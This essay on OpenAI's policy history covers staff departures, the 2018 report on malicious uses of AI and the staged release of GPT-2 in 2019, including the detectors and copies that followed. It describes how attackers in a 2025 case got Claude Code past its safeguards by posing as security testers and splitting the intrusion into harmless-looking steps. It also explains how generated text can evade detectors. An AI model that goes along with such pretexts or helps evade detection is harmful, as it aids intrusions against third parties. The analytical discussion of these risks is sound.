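Altman published a new statement, *Our principles*, on 26 April 2026. Near the beginning, he raised the question of who will hold power in the future. *OpenAI redefines its mission* (heise online, 2026) compared the statement with the Charter and found the statement more personal, more political and less concerned with AGI. OpenAI has kept the Charter on its website.

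### What became of the team

The first big loss came around the end of 2020, when Dario Amodei left. A commenter on the forum thread *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI* noted that Clark and the safety researcher Chris Olah were leaving too, and took this as a reason to think worse of OpenAI's effect on AI risk. Clark helped found Anthropic, a competing laboratory, and is now its Head of Public Benefit, according to ITU's *Commissioner — Jack Clark*. Askell also moved there. Of the three people in the 2019 interview, only Brundage remained at OpenAI.

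Brundage later became head of policy research and then Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness, with a team that studied how prepared OpenAI and the world were for AGI. On 23 October 2024 he announced that he was leaving after more than six years. OpenAI broke up his team at the same time. Its economists moved under Ronnie Chatterji, the new chief economist, and its other members joined various teams. Krueger had already resigned that May.

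In its Charter, OpenAI said that it expected to publish less about AI systems and that sharing policy research would matter more. Six years later Brundage, its most senior policy researcher, left partly because he wanted more freedom to publish. He wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that he also wanted to be more independent and work on problems across the whole industry. He thought it reasonable for a company to put some limits on publication, and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's policies, but the constraints had become too much for him.

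*OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) reported that Brundage's job had also narrowed. He had once worked on safety testing and on current questions of national and international governance, but by the end he dealt only with AGI. Other people had taken over nearer-term policy. Anna Makanju, a former national security official in the Obama administration, had led OpenAI's first approaches to governments, and Chris Lehane, a veteran political operative, had become vice president of global affairs. Meyer suggested that losing the economists may have finally prompted Brundage to leave, though Brundage did not give this as a reason. Brundage left on fairly good terms, and OpenAI offered him money, computing credits and early access to models for his future work. He had not decided whether to accept, because he feared the help might compromise his independence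 or appear to.

By 2026 OpenAI's main policy staff did the kind of work that Clark had contrasted with his own. Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* described Lehane as the company's top lobbyist and reported three new hires for state policy alone. Jessica Schumer, a former Obama official and the daughter of the Senate's Democratic leader, came from Amazon. Caulder Harvill-Childs, a Republican, came from Meta, and Thomas MacLellan had spent more than twenty years in cybersecurity and public policy. Lehane wanted large states to adopt similar rules, which would serve as a national standard while Congress failed to pass one. Axios reported that OpenAI had already influenced the AI transparency laws of California and New York.

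OpenAI also hired Ann O'Leary, former chief of staff to California governor Gavin Newsom, as vice president of global policy, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Rising Big Tech Giant Taps Ex-Newsom, Hillary Advisor*. These hires are sensible because OpenAI now has many products and dozens of legislatures are writing laws about them. But their backgrounds are in politics and corporate public affairs, and their announced jobs don't include publishing research that OpenAI might dislike.

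A few people have done both kinds of work. Brittany Smith, OpenAI's head of policy in Britain, previously helped build DeepMind's first policy and ethics research team, according to the Centre for Science and Policy's *Brittany Smith*.

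## The 2018 report on malicious uses of AI

In February 2018, three OpenAI employees and 23 other people published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), a report on how criminals, terrorists and governments might use AI to do harm. It discusses how to forecast such uses, prevent them and limit the damage, and whether AI researchers should withhold some of their findings. Two months later, OpenAI wrote in its Charter that it expected to publish less, and in 2019 it applied some of the report's ideas to GPT-2.

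### The workshop and the authors

The report began with a workshop called "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence", held in Oxford on 19 and 20 February 2017. Miles Brundage and Shahar Avin chaired it. Brundage was then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and later joined OpenAI. Avin worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which studies threats to humanity's survival.

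On the first day, specialists in cybersecurity, AI and robotics gave talks, and the participants discussed possible attacks, then possible defences. They met under the Chatham House rule, which lets people repeat what they hear but not say who said it. A smaller group returned the next day and voted on which defences looked useful and feasible. Brundage, Avin and others then wrote a draft and sent it to everyone who had attended.

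The 26 authors came from 14 institutions, according to Gizmodo. They included Peter Eckersley of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online, and two employees of the security company Endgame. The three at OpenAI were Jack Clark, Michael Page and Dario Amodei. Authors are listed in order of contribution, and Clark is third, Page twenty-third and Amodei last, so Clark probably did most of OpenAI's share. Page and Amanda Askell had yet to join OpenAI when they attended the workshop, and both came from the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity.

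Three people from DeepMind took part in the workshop: Victoria Krakovna, Ben Laurie and Jan Leike. None became an author, though Brundage and colleagues thanked Leike for his help. No one has publicly explained why, and the three may just have been busy. As a result, OpenAI was the only leading AI laboratory with its name on the report.

### Why AI matters for security

Brundage and colleagues considered only deliberate harm done with technology that already existed or was plausible within five years. They left out mass unemployment, the danger that competing developers would neglect safety, and accidents, which Amodei and others had covered in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Their argument starts from six properties of AI.

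| Property | What it means | Why it matters to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Dual use | The same ability can serve good or harmful ends | A drone that delivers parcels differs little from one that delivers explosives |
| Efficiency and scale | A trained system can work faster or more cheaply than a person, and more copies do more work | One attacker can reach many more victims |
| Superhuman ability | Programs already beat the best players at chess and Go | Some attacks become possible that no person could carry out |
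| Anonymity and distance | Nobody has to be present or look at the victim | An attack is harder to trace and may trouble the conscience less |
| Rapid diffusion | Other researchers reproduce many new algorithms within days or weeks | More people can get hold of the tools |
| New weaknesses | AI systems fail in ways that people do not | Attackers can turn other people's AI systems against them |

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* derived three changes from these properties. The first was that existing threats would grow. The main example was phishing, in which a fraudster sends a trustworthy-looking message to steal money or passwords. Ordinary phishing sends everyone the same message and pays only because it is cheap. Spear phishing, which tailors the message to one person, works much better but takes skilled labour.

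Automation could make an unprofitable fraud profitable. Suppose, to take an invented example, that each tailored message takes £40 worth of a fraudster's time, and one recipient in twenty loses £500. The average return is £25 a message, so the fraud loses money. If a program can write an equally convincing message for 10p, the same fraud makes almost £25 a message. Poorer people also become profitable targets, because at the same success rate the fraudster makes money from anyone with more than £2 to lose.

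The second change was that new threats would appear. Few people can imitate another person's voice convincingly, but software was learning to do so from recordings. No team of people could choose a path for every drone in a large swarm, but a program might. Defenders would also create new risks by adopting AI. A self-driving car may misread an image of a stop sign after someone alters a few pixels, even though a person would still recognize it. If many cars run the same software, one trick could make them all fail at once.

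Finally, Brundage and colleagues expected the typical attack to become more effective, more precisely targeted, harder to trace, and more likely to exploit weaknesses in AI systems. This follows fairly directly from the first two changes. In the past, attackers usually had to choose between hitting many people and hitting them accurately, and cheap automation would make that choice less necessary.

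### Computers, bodies and politics

Brundage and colleagues applied this reasoning to digital, physical and political security, and illustrated each with short stories. In the main digital story, a woman manages a building's security robot. A program infers from her online profile that she likes model trains and shows her an advertisement for a sale at a nearby shop. The brochure she asks for contains malicious software, which steals her password for the robot.

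This part had the strongest evidence, though it came from experiments by security researchers. The company ZeroFox had shown that a program could write tweets suited to each user's interests and get many people to click on a link. Hyrum Anderson and Bobby Filar of Endgame, who co-wrote the report, had worked on programs that learned to disguise malicious software from antivirus tools. But Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented case of criminals using AI in an attack. In a survey at Black Hat, a security conference, 62 per cent of respondents expected such an attack within a year.

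In the report's story of a physical attack, an assassin buys a cleaning robot of the same make that a ministry uses, hides a bomb inside and lets it follow the ministry's own robots indoors. It sweeps floors until it recognises the finance minister's face, then drives up to her and explodes. OpenAI's *Preparing for malicious uses of AI* (2018), an announcement by Clark, Page and Amodei, compared such scenarios with the ones in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which also had a cleaning robot. The robot in the earlier paper did harm because its designers made a mistake, whereas the assassin's robot does what its owner wants.

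Terrorist groups were already using drones flown by people. Brundage and colleagues feared that autonomy would let one person launch many at once, while defences such as radar and nets would remain too expensive for most places. They thought governments could find drone manufacturers more easily than software makers. One company, DJI, had about 70 per cent of the consumer drone market, so rules for a few firms could make most drones harder to misuse.

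In the political story, a man angry about corruption posts rants online and buys smoke bombs for a protest. The police arrest him at work because a government computer system has predicted that he will cause trouble, and an officer tells him he can't argue with 99.9 per cent accuracy. But if the system wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand, it will flag about 10,000 innocent people in a country of ten million. Many authoritarian governments already had data on most of their citizens but could not afford enough people to study it, and AI would remove that limit.

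Brundage and colleagues also worried that forged video could deceive voters and help a guilty politician dismiss a real recording as a fake. Face-swapping deepfakes spread while they were writing the report. Reddit and other websites began to remove the videos, which Brundage and colleagues thought had probably slowed the spread among less skilled users. The removals were their best current example of companies limiting a harmful use of AI after the software was public.

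### Four recommendations

The report's general recommendations were these:

1. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers to investigate and prevent malicious uses.
2. AI researchers should take dual use seriously, let it influence what they work on, and warn the people affected when they can foresee a harmful use.
3. The field should borrow good practices from subjects with more experience of dual use, such as computer security.
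4. More kinds of people should join the discussion, including ethicists, businesses, security experts and the public.

The first two recommendations came from a concern raised at the workshop. Participants worried that officials who did not understand AI might write bad laws, and that researchers might avoid the subject for fear of bad publicity, lost funding or early regulation, leaving officials with nobody to learn from. Clark followed the first recommendation in April 2018, when he told Congress in written testimony that he would be "delighted to facilitate a workshop" in Washington on malicious uses (Clark).

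In their third and most practical recommendation, Brundage and colleagues proposed borrowing practices such as red teaming, in which an organisation has its own experts or outsiders attack its systems to find weak points before an enemy does. Their other recommendations were calls for attention and discussion, and it would be hard to show that a laboratory had broken them. The first also included a request that officials not impede research unless the benefits justified it, which an AI laboratory would have gladly accepted. The mildness was partly deliberate, since Brundage and colleagues said they mainly wanted to identify subjects for further study.

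### Three ways to share less

The proposals on openness were more controversial, because AI researchers were used to publishing their papers and often their code. Brundage and colleagues pointed out that openness is a matter of degree. A laboratory can describe an achievement vaguely, publish an outline of the algorithm, or release the code, the trained model and a tutorial. The less it releases, the more skill and computing power others need to reproduce the result, whether they are criminals or honest researchers.

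The first proposal in "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" was to assess the risks of some research before publication. A laboratory would ask what could happen if everyone had the new ability, then decide how much to release. The report's example was software that imitates a chosen person's voice, which the company Lyrebird was preparing to offer as a service. The report described possible institutions that would hold back such work until someone found a safe way to use it, while ensuring that the researchers still got credit for being first.

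A laboratory could also offer access through a central service. Customers would send requests to the laboratory's computers and receive answers, but never the program itself. The laboratory could forbid harmful uses, limit how fast anyone used the service and cut off people who broke the rules. Companies already sold image recognition this way. However, a customer might send enough requests to build a copy from the answers. The arrangement would also give the laboratory a great deal of power, and some people at the workshop thought such concentration of power was the biggest threat from AI.

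The last proposal was to share dangerous results only with selected organisations. Members might have to show that their security was good and accept random inspections by other members or an outside agency. They could then study a new hacking tool together and publish it more widely if they found it harmless. Companies already shared information about cyberattacks in similar groups. Deciding who gets in is difficult because a group chosen by the leading laboratories could easily shut out their competitors and critics.

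Brundage and colleagues recognised that a company might use safety as an excuse to keep secrets from competitors. They therefore wanted anyone who withheld research to give their reasons publicly, so that others could judge those reasons. When OpenAI held back GPT-2 a year later, Brundage told 80,000 Hours that the company had explained its decision openly to encourage debate.

### The comparison with software flaws

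Much of the thinking about secrecy came from computer security. A "zero-day" is a software flaw that is not yet publicly known, so defenders have had zero days to prepare. Someone who finds one normally tells the software's maker privately. The two agree on how long the maker has to write a patch (a fix that users can install) before the finder publishes. Users are safer, other researchers learn from the flaw, and the finder gets the credit and often some protection from being sued.

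This works reasonably well for flaws in AI systems. A researcher who finds that a car misreads altered stop signs can warn the manufacturer and wait. But Brundage and colleagues listed several unanswered questions. It was unclear what a patch would be for a system that had learned its behaviour from data, since fixing one weakness might make the system less accurate or more expensive to run. It was also unclear whether to warn an algorithm's developers or the companies using it. And AI systems might be so widely insecure that everyone should presume them vulnerable, in which case a private warning would achieve little.

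The comparison is much weaker when a system is dangerous because it works as intended. A program that imitates voices perfectly has no flaw for its maker to fix. The weakness is that people trust a familiar voice, and fixing that would mean changing the habits of everyone who uses a telephone. Brundage and colleagues themselves expected protecting people from manipulation to be much harder than protecting computers from hackers.

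A delay can still be useful, because it gives banks time to introduce better identity checks. But a software researcher can publish once the patch is out, whereas a laboratory with a voice program has no obvious date when publication becomes safe. Another laboratory may also build the same program while the first one waits.

### Objections and doubts

The University of Cambridge announced the report as a response to a "clear and present danger" and said it forecast rapid growth in cybercrime and the misuse of drones over the next decade. The report itself was more cautious. It used scenarios to illustrate what was plausible and warned that some might never happen or might prove technically impossible.

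Silicon Republic's *State surveillance and automated warfare* (2018) included comments from a critic of the report who thought it impossible to regulate the uses of AI because nobody can anticipate them. He said people had only science fiction, such as the television series *Black Mirror*, to go on. He also complained that the report did not distinguish between misuses of personal data that a law could prevent and those it could not.

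The first complaint goes too far. Nobody can list every future use of AI, but security researchers had already built working versions of several attacks. However, the report attaches no probabilities to its scenarios, so readers can't tell the likely ones from the unlikely ones. The complaint about data is stronger. The model-train fraud depends on access to a woman's personal information, so data protection law is an obvious defence. Brundage and colleagues discussed technical ways to protect privacy, but cited Europe's new data protection law as an example of a rule that was hard to apply to machine learning.

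Another objection was that open publication lets researchers build on one another's work and helps the people who design defences. Brundage and colleagues accepted much of this argument. They thought secrecy might do little harm if it applied to a handful of papers, as in biotechnology, but that it would need new institutions if it became common. They were also wary of copying the export controls that governments had placed on cryptography, which, like AI, consists of algorithms that run on ordinary computers and have many legitimate uses.

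*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* questioned whether secrecy would work at all, since some laboratories would not comply and a well-funded government could steal the code. At most, secrecy was expected to reduce the risk from less capable attackers, and only in combination with better defences. The report reached no conclusion on whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage in the long run, and many disagreements among its 26 authors remained unresolved.

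### The forecasts and later events

The report looked five years ahead, to February 2023, but events in 2025 are a better test of its forecasts. Its forecast about imitated voices has come true. In May 2025 the FBI warned that people were impersonating senior American officials with text messages and AI-generated voice messages to get into the accounts of other officials and their contacts. Brundage and colleagues had feared a similar combination of voice imitation and spear phishing.

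The assassination by cleaning robot does not appear to have happened. That does not disprove the report's general forecast of physical attacks, which mostly concerned drones. Of the three scenarios, this one was the least likely to spread quickly, because an attacker has to buy, modify and deliver each robot, whereas a voice program costs almost nothing to copy.

The forecast about automated hacking also looks accurate, though this case came after the period the report covered. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its program Claude Code to attack about thirty organisations, and had broken into a few. By Anthropic's own estimate, the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The company also said that Claude's output sometimes included made-up passwords or public information presented as secret, so people still had to check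 the results.

The case also tested access through a central service. The attackers did not have their own copy of Claude, so Anthropic could see what they were doing and close their accounts. But they had told Claude that they worked for a security firm testing its clients' defences, and had divided the attack into steps that each looked harmless. They had broken into some of their targets by the time Anthropic stopped them.

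## The staged release of GPT-2 in 2019

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could continue a piece of English text for a page or more, and released only the smallest of its four versions. It published the other three over the next nine months and studied the effects between releases, a method it came to call staged release. This was the first large test of the 2018 report's proposals on openness. Most of the record was written by OpenAI's own staff, who had an interest in defending the decision. The main outside account is Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, which draws on 42 interviews with people in AI research, some of them at OpenAI.

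### What GPT-2 could do

The announcement, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), had seven authors, including Clark, Brundage and Dario Amodei. They had trained GPT-2 only to predict the next word of a text. The program calculates a probability for each possible next word. To write, it picks one of the likely words, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The training text came from 8 million web pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to. OpenAI kept only pages whose links had earned at least three points from other users, as a rough test of quality.

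The largest version of GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that determine the program's predictions and are adjusted during training. That was more than ten times as many as OpenAI's first GPT, from 2018. Larger versions wrote more coherently. GPT-2 could also answer questions, summarise and translate a little without being trained for those tasks, because the web contains many examples of people doing them.

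In the best-known sample, OpenAI's staff gave GPT-2 two sentences about scientists who discover English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. GPT-2 continued the story with Jorge Pérez, an evolutionary biologist from the University of La Paz, who finds the herd's valley. It gave the unicorns four horns. OpenAI had picked its samples by hand and said that a good one took a few tries. On subjects common on the web, such as Brexit, about half the attempts were reasonable. On technical subjects it often did badly, and it sometimes described fires burning under water.

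### Why OpenAI withheld it

OpenAI named four harmful uses: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or fake posts on social media, and spam or phishing. All four depend on producing large amounts of text with little effort, which was also the concern in the 2018 report's discussion of phishing.

A senior member of OpenAI, whom Shevlane called Cameron, described how the decision came about. Staff tried GPT-2 out during 2018 and began to compare it with deepfakes. Some people told Cameron not to release it before the American elections that November. Around the turn of the year, Cameron used it in an airport to generate false stories about Theresa May and Brexit, and about the singer Miley Cyrus shoplifting. Colleagues became more worried after Cameron posted some samples for them.

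OpenAI also had other motives for withholding GPT-2. In January 2019, Google researchers described a related system and listed "generating realistic, long articles" among its exciting applications. Cameron and others expected Google to say little about the dangers and wanted to shape the discussion first. Cameron also thought progress was so fast that laboratories had to start changing their publishing habits before the need became urgent, so OpenAI withheld GPT-2 partly as a precaution and partly as practice for later systems.

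In February OpenAI published a technical paper and the small model, but not the larger models, the training data or the training code. It said it was unsure whether the decision was right and acknowledged that some other researchers could reproduce the work. It hoped to limit how many would do so at first and to give people time to discuss the consequences. It promised to discuss the strategy again within six months but did not yet promise to release the larger models. OpenAI introduced the term "staged release" in an update in May.

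### The four steps

| Month in 2019 | Parameters in the model released | What OpenAI had learned by then |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Its own staff could produce convincing false news with the largest model |
| May | 355 million | Talk of misuse on public forums had declined, and many groups could already train a model of this size |
| August | 774 million | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2, and readers found selected samples almost as credible as real news |
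| November | 1.5 billion | Readers found the largest model only slightly more credible than the 774-million one, and there was still no strong evidence of misuse |

(OpenAI first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

If nobody misuses a small model in a staged release, that does not show whether the model is harmless or just too weak to be worth misusing. Only the second explanation gives a reason to worry about the next size up. OpenAI partly addressed this problem by giving outside researchers private access to the larger models.

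The August release is also evidence against the idea that OpenAI based the schedule on its findings. OpenAI wrote that the research on readers made it "generally more cautious" about releasing language models, but it released the next one in the same announcement. By then several other groups had built similar systems, which reduced the value of waiting. Cameron admitted to Shevlane that the spread of such models contributed to the final release in November.

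### The four research partners

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), which OpenAI first published in August and updated in November, contains the fullest evidence. OpenAI had four partners. Cornell University studied whether people believed GPT-2's text, and the Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism studied how extremists could use it. The University of Oregon was developing tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin was studying how well statistical methods could detect the text after someone had retrained the model on a specialised subject. Only Cornell and Middlebury had full results in the November report.

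Under the terms of the loan, a partner could not share the model or use it commercially, had to report on its progress every four weeks, and had to show OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher. OpenAI could refuse permission to publish only on safety grounds, but its summary of the terms included no outside arbiter to decide what counted as a safety ground. The partner's legal liability was unlimited, while OpenAI's was small.

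Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain of Politiwatch had each of the three larger GPT-2 models continue the opening of a real *New York Times* article 20 times. They picked the three or four most readable results from each model. About 66 per cent of readers found the chosen texts from the 355-million-parameter model credible. For the two largest models the figure was about 75 per cent, which was statistically similar to the rating for real *Times* articles. In results OpenAI reported in August, one group of readers had rated the real articles higher, at 83 per cent against 72 per cent for the generated texts.

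These ratings describe GPT-2 at its best, with a person discarding the bad texts. A small propaganda office might work this way, but a program posting thousands of messages unattended would not. Kreps and McCain therefore ran a second study in which a program removed stray advertisements and similar extraneous text, but nobody chose the stories. OpenAI generated 300 stories per model, and 200 people rated each model's stories for clarity, accuracy and believability. On a ten-point scale, the averages were 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the largest.

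The gap in average score between the two largest models was not statistically significant, and OpenAI cited the small increase as a reason to release the largest. But the gap may still be real, and Kreps and McCain presumed that a bigger sample would confirm it. The largest model also received more of the highest scores, which would matter more than the average to someone who generates many stories and uses only the best.

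The second study had other limits. Every story began with the same sentence, about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, so the ratings are weak evidence about stories on health rumours or local politics. The participants were more often female, Democratic and well educated than Americans in general. Kreps and McCain also tested the models one after another, not side by side. They measured whether people found a story credible, not whether it would change a vote or make anyone share it. Some readers' comments were still worrying. Several readers explained away mistakes because the story seemed plausible, and although some suspected "fake news", none wrote that they thought a machine had produced it.

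At Middlebury, Alex Newhouse, Jason Blazakis and Kris McGuffie collected writings from four ideologies: white supremacy, Marxism-Leninism, anarchism and jihadist Islamism. They trained GPT-2 further on each collection, a step known as fine-tuning, and generated about 50 texts per ideology, each beginning with the words "The greatest danger facing the world today is". The four models soon produced text with the vocabulary of their sources, and a clustering program could mostly sort the texts by ideology.

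The experiment showed that propaganda of this kind could be produced, but not that any extremist group was producing it or that it would win recruits. Newhouse, Blazakis and McGuffie had no direct measure of ideology, so they used keywords and topics, which can miss a text that uses an ideology's vocabulary but argues for something else. One text from the white supremacist model, for example, called for the destruction of Christianity before returning to its attack on Islam. The researchers planned a survey to test whether experts and ordinary readers could tell the generated texts from real ones.

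OpenAI's staff ran initial bias tests while the University of Oregon worked on better ones. They read at least 100 continuations of each prompt and found, for example, that GPT-2 usually described "the criminal" as a man. The models with 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters did not differ significantly in their gender, racial or religious biases. Solaiman and colleagues called these tests preliminary, since a different prompt might give a different result and the field had no standard method.

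### Looking for attackers

OpenAI's staff watched for misuse themselves, and sorted possible attackers into three tiers:

1. People with little skill or money, like the Twitter users who in 2016 got Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post offensive messages.
2. People with moderate programming skills who could build a harmful product, such as a tool for spam.
3. "Advanced persistent threats", which are skilled, well-funded groups with long-term aims, often working for a state.

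Solaiman and colleagues monitored public websites and forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate campaigns. Some users there discussed misusing GPT-2, and a few announced plans to do so, but the researchers found no clear sharing of malicious code and no large-scale misuse. The people discussing it seemed to understand little about machine learning. The researchers thought that press coverage of GPT-2 had prompted the discussion. If so, OpenAI's warning had drawn the attention of some of the people it feared would misuse the model.

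This monitoring can reveal amateurs but is nearly useless against the third tier, whose members do not plan operations on public forums. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged this, and added that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models. OpenAI said it could not devote significant resources to fighting such groups. The monitoring also covered a period before OpenAI released the largest model, so it was weak evidence of how attackers would use that model.

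### Detecting GPT-2's text

Releasing GPT-2 would have been less risky if websites could reliably recognise synthetic text. OpenAI first tried a simple detector that counted words and pairs of words. It was right 88 per cent of the time on text from the 124-million-parameter model, but only 74 per cent on text from the largest model. Guessing would have scored 50 per cent.

Detection accuracy depends largely on how GPT-2 is set up, and an attacker can choose the setting that makes detection hardest. The program can draw each word from its whole vocabulary or only from the most likely candidates. When OpenAI restricted it to the 40 most likely words, the simple detector's accuracy rose to 97 per cent for the smallest model and 93 per cent for the largest, probably because the text became more predictable.

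OpenAI then built a stronger detector from RoBERTa, an existing language model that reads text but does not generate it. The detector recognised the largest GPT-2's text with about 95 per cent accuracy. It needed roughly 70 English words to get above 90 per cent, so it would do worse on short social media posts. When OpenAI trained it on text from one setting and tested it on another, its accuracy sometimes fell to about 50 per cent. Training it on a mixture of settings helped, but an attacker could also fine-tune GPT-2 or use another model.

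Even if the detector were consistently 95 per cent accurate, most of the texts it flagged on a website could be human-written. OpenAI's tests used 5,000 human texts and 5,000 synthetic ones, but synthetic text was presumably rare on most websites in 2019. Suppose that 1 per cent of texts are synthetic and that the detector errs 5 per cent of the time on each class. Out of 10,000 texts, it would correctly flag 95 of the 100 synthetic ones and wrongly flag 495 of the 9,900 human ones. Only about 16 per cent of the 590 flagged texts would be synthetic, so a website that deleted them all would delete about five human texts for every synthetic one.

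OpenAI estimated that a working detector would need to be 99.9 to 99.99 per cent accurate. With an error rate of 0.1 per cent on each class, about 91 per cent of the flagged texts in this example would be synthetic. In November OpenAI said that its own detector was not accurate enough to use alone and recommended combining it with human judgment and metadata, such as how fast an account posts. It published the detector to help researchers, and accepted that attackers could use it to practise evading detection.

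The Middlebury researchers tested a detector called Grover, which missed most of the text from their fine-tuned models but rarely flagged human writing. They suggested using it more modestly, to screen groups of accounts. If Grover flagged even 1 or 2 per cent of a group's posts, they argued, an investigator would have reason to suspect machine-generated text. This works only if Grover wrongly flags far less than 1 per cent of human texts, and the Middlebury sample was too small to establish that.

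### The objections, and OpenAI's replies

Many AI researchers thought the decision was a publicity stunt, meant to make the program sound more impressive than it was. According to Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, OpenAI had given some news organisations access to a demonstration, while most researchers had only the small model. One researcher joked on Twitter that GPT-2 was dangerous because it had beaten the previous record by 0.8 points on a test using Wikipedia articles.

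The joke was accurate about that test, which measures how well a program predicts text. Lower scores are better, and GPT-2 scored 17.5 against the previous record of 18.3. But on LAMBADA, which requires a program to use a whole passage to predict its last word, the record fell from 99 to 8.6. GPT-2 used familiar methods but was much more coherent over long passages, which was the quality that mattered for false news.

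Shevlane explained well why the accusation of hype was so hard to avoid. A powerful new ability brings a laboratory scientific credit and also creates a risk, so any warning about the risk sounds like a claim to the credit. University researchers already resented the attention company laboratories received.

Clark did not really deny that OpenAI had sought publicity. On the day of the release, he told 80,000 Hours that OpenAI was like a manufacturer whose lawn mower sometimes leaks oil. Most manufacturers would not lead their press campaign with the leak, but OpenAI had led with the risks because reporters felt that the risks of AI received too little coverage. Brundage said that researchers had withheld results before, but that OpenAI had explicitly cited misuse as its reason and was trying to make this a norm for AI laboratories. Askell stressed honesty, saying that OpenAI was telling people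 what it had withheld and why so that those who disagreed could at least follow its reasoning.

These replies deal well with the charge of secrecy but less well with the harm to reproducibility. AI researchers normally share their trained models so that others can verify claims about their performance and build on them. Nobody outside OpenAI could do this with the largest GPT-2 unless OpenAI approved the project. In May OpenAI published about 250,000 text samples for each model and setting, which were enough for detection research but did not let anyone test the largest model with new prompts.

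Rowan Zellers, a researcher at the University of Washington, argued that withholding the model was more dangerous than releasing it, because researchers needed to study the system to design defences against it. In May he and his colleagues published Grover, which they had trained to write and detect false news. In their tests, people rated Grover's propaganda as more trustworthy than propaganda written by people, and the largest version detected text from Grover models with 92 per cent accuracy. They kept the largest generators off the web at first but sent them to researchers who asked by email.

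Zellers' method let far more people work on defences than OpenAI's four partnerships did, but it was much less secure. He told Shevlane that he checked applicants by searching for their names on Google. Solaiman and colleagues responded to the general argument for release by saying that releasing a model enables misuse as well as defence, and that the defences are imperfect.

### The students who copied it

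The remaining objection was that others would soon copy GPT-2, and this proved largely correct. In June 2019 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had replicated the largest model and would publish it unless someone changed his mind. He had spent about 200 hours on it, and Google had given him free computing time that he estimated was worth about $43,000.

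Leahy had assumed OpenAI was hoarding information out of greed. He emailed the company, and by the next day he was talking to Clark and some of GPT-2's creators. Clark explained the possible misuses in more detail than OpenAI had in public. Leahy liked him and took the risks more seriously afterwards, but he still meant to publish.

A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that studies the safety of superintelligent AI, then persuaded Leahy with a different argument. The researcher did not think GPT-2 would do much harm, but argued that AI researchers should get used to letting one another take time over a release, because later systems might be dangerous. Leahy did not want to be known as the first person to break such a norm, so he kept his model private. The model later turned out to be worse than OpenAI's.

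Two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, made the opposite choice and in August published a 1.5-billion-parameter model that performed a little worse than OpenAI's largest but better than its second largest. They wanted to show how easy such a model was to build. They too used free computing from Google, worth $500,000, though most of it went on nine further attempts that did not improve on the first. Gokaslan thought that a patient person could build one for under $10,000. The two had emailed technical questions to some of GPT-2's authors and received no reply. They did not consult OpenAI's policy team before publishing.

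Gokaslan said Google's motives were partly commercial. Code for a large model has to suit a particular kind of chip, so each copy of GPT-2 that ran on Google's chips advertised them. OpenAI could appeal to a student's conscience, as it did with Leahy, but it had little to offer a company that sold computing power.

In September the software company Salesforce published a 1.6-billion-parameter model called CTRL, which let users choose the style of the text, and the Grover team released its largest generator. But Hugging Face, which generally favoured open models, and the Israeli company AI21 said they would not publish any model larger than OpenAI had released, although AI21 thought the risk overrated. The chip maker Nvidia trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters and published the code but not the model.

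Shevlane called staged release a "partial success". He estimated that a malicious person had to wait four to seven months to download something like the largest GPT-2, which would otherwise have been available in February. This gave OpenAI and the laboratories that cooperated some time, but it is harder to say whether anyone used it well. The delay produced the detection research and the partner studies, but no defence that websites could rely on. OpenAI also had trouble tracking its competitors' attempts to copy the model. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that they mostly could not learn how far other groups had got, and they recommended better communication between laboratories.

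### The Partnership on AI's project on publication

OpenAI wanted the Partnership on AI, which it had joined in 2017, to turn this decision into a wider practice. In March 2019 the two organisations hosted a dinner for researchers and managers to discuss when to publish risky work. The guests could not agree on whether companies should check for malicious uses before publication. But a Partnership employee told Shevlane that one guest, who had recently designed the review process at a large laboratory, left interested in adding such a check.

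In June the two organisations began a joint project to collect questions that scientists could ask before publishing, along with ways of reaching a decision. Some members tried early versions that year. Facebook, Microsoft and Amazon used one of the Partnership's committees to help design a competition for detecting deepfakes. Salesforce consulted the Partnership before releasing CTRL, but its decision to publish was the opposite of OpenAI's conclusion.

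In May 2021, the Partnership published the result, *Managing the Risks of AI Research*, which made two recommendations to each of three groups. Researchers should disclose more about their work and routinely discuss its possible consequences. Research leaders should review those consequences earlier and praise staff who point out bad ones. Conferences and journals should consider possible consequences in peer review and set up a separate process for risky papers.

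These habits were sensible but voluntary, and they did not settle the question OpenAI had faced in February 2019 of how dangerous a model must be before a laboratory withholds it. Staged release never became a general rule, and laboratories continued to decide for themselves what to publish.

### The dispute in 2025

Six years later, OpenAI and Brundage disagreed publicly about what the staged release had meant. By then the model was harmless by any ordinary standard. In *GPT-2 five years later*, Willison (2024) noted that anyone could train a model of its class for around $20. He was commenting on an essay in which Clark looked back on the decision and observed that people can be right about the future and still be unlikely to get the timing right.

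In a March 2025 statement on safety, OpenAI said it expected AGI to arrive gradually. It had once expected a sudden leap, and it said that people who expect one can only practise for it by "treating the systems of today with outsized caution relative to their apparent power". It gave its handling of GPT-2 as an example. It now preferred "iterative deployment", which means releasing systems, watching how people use them and improving the safeguards.

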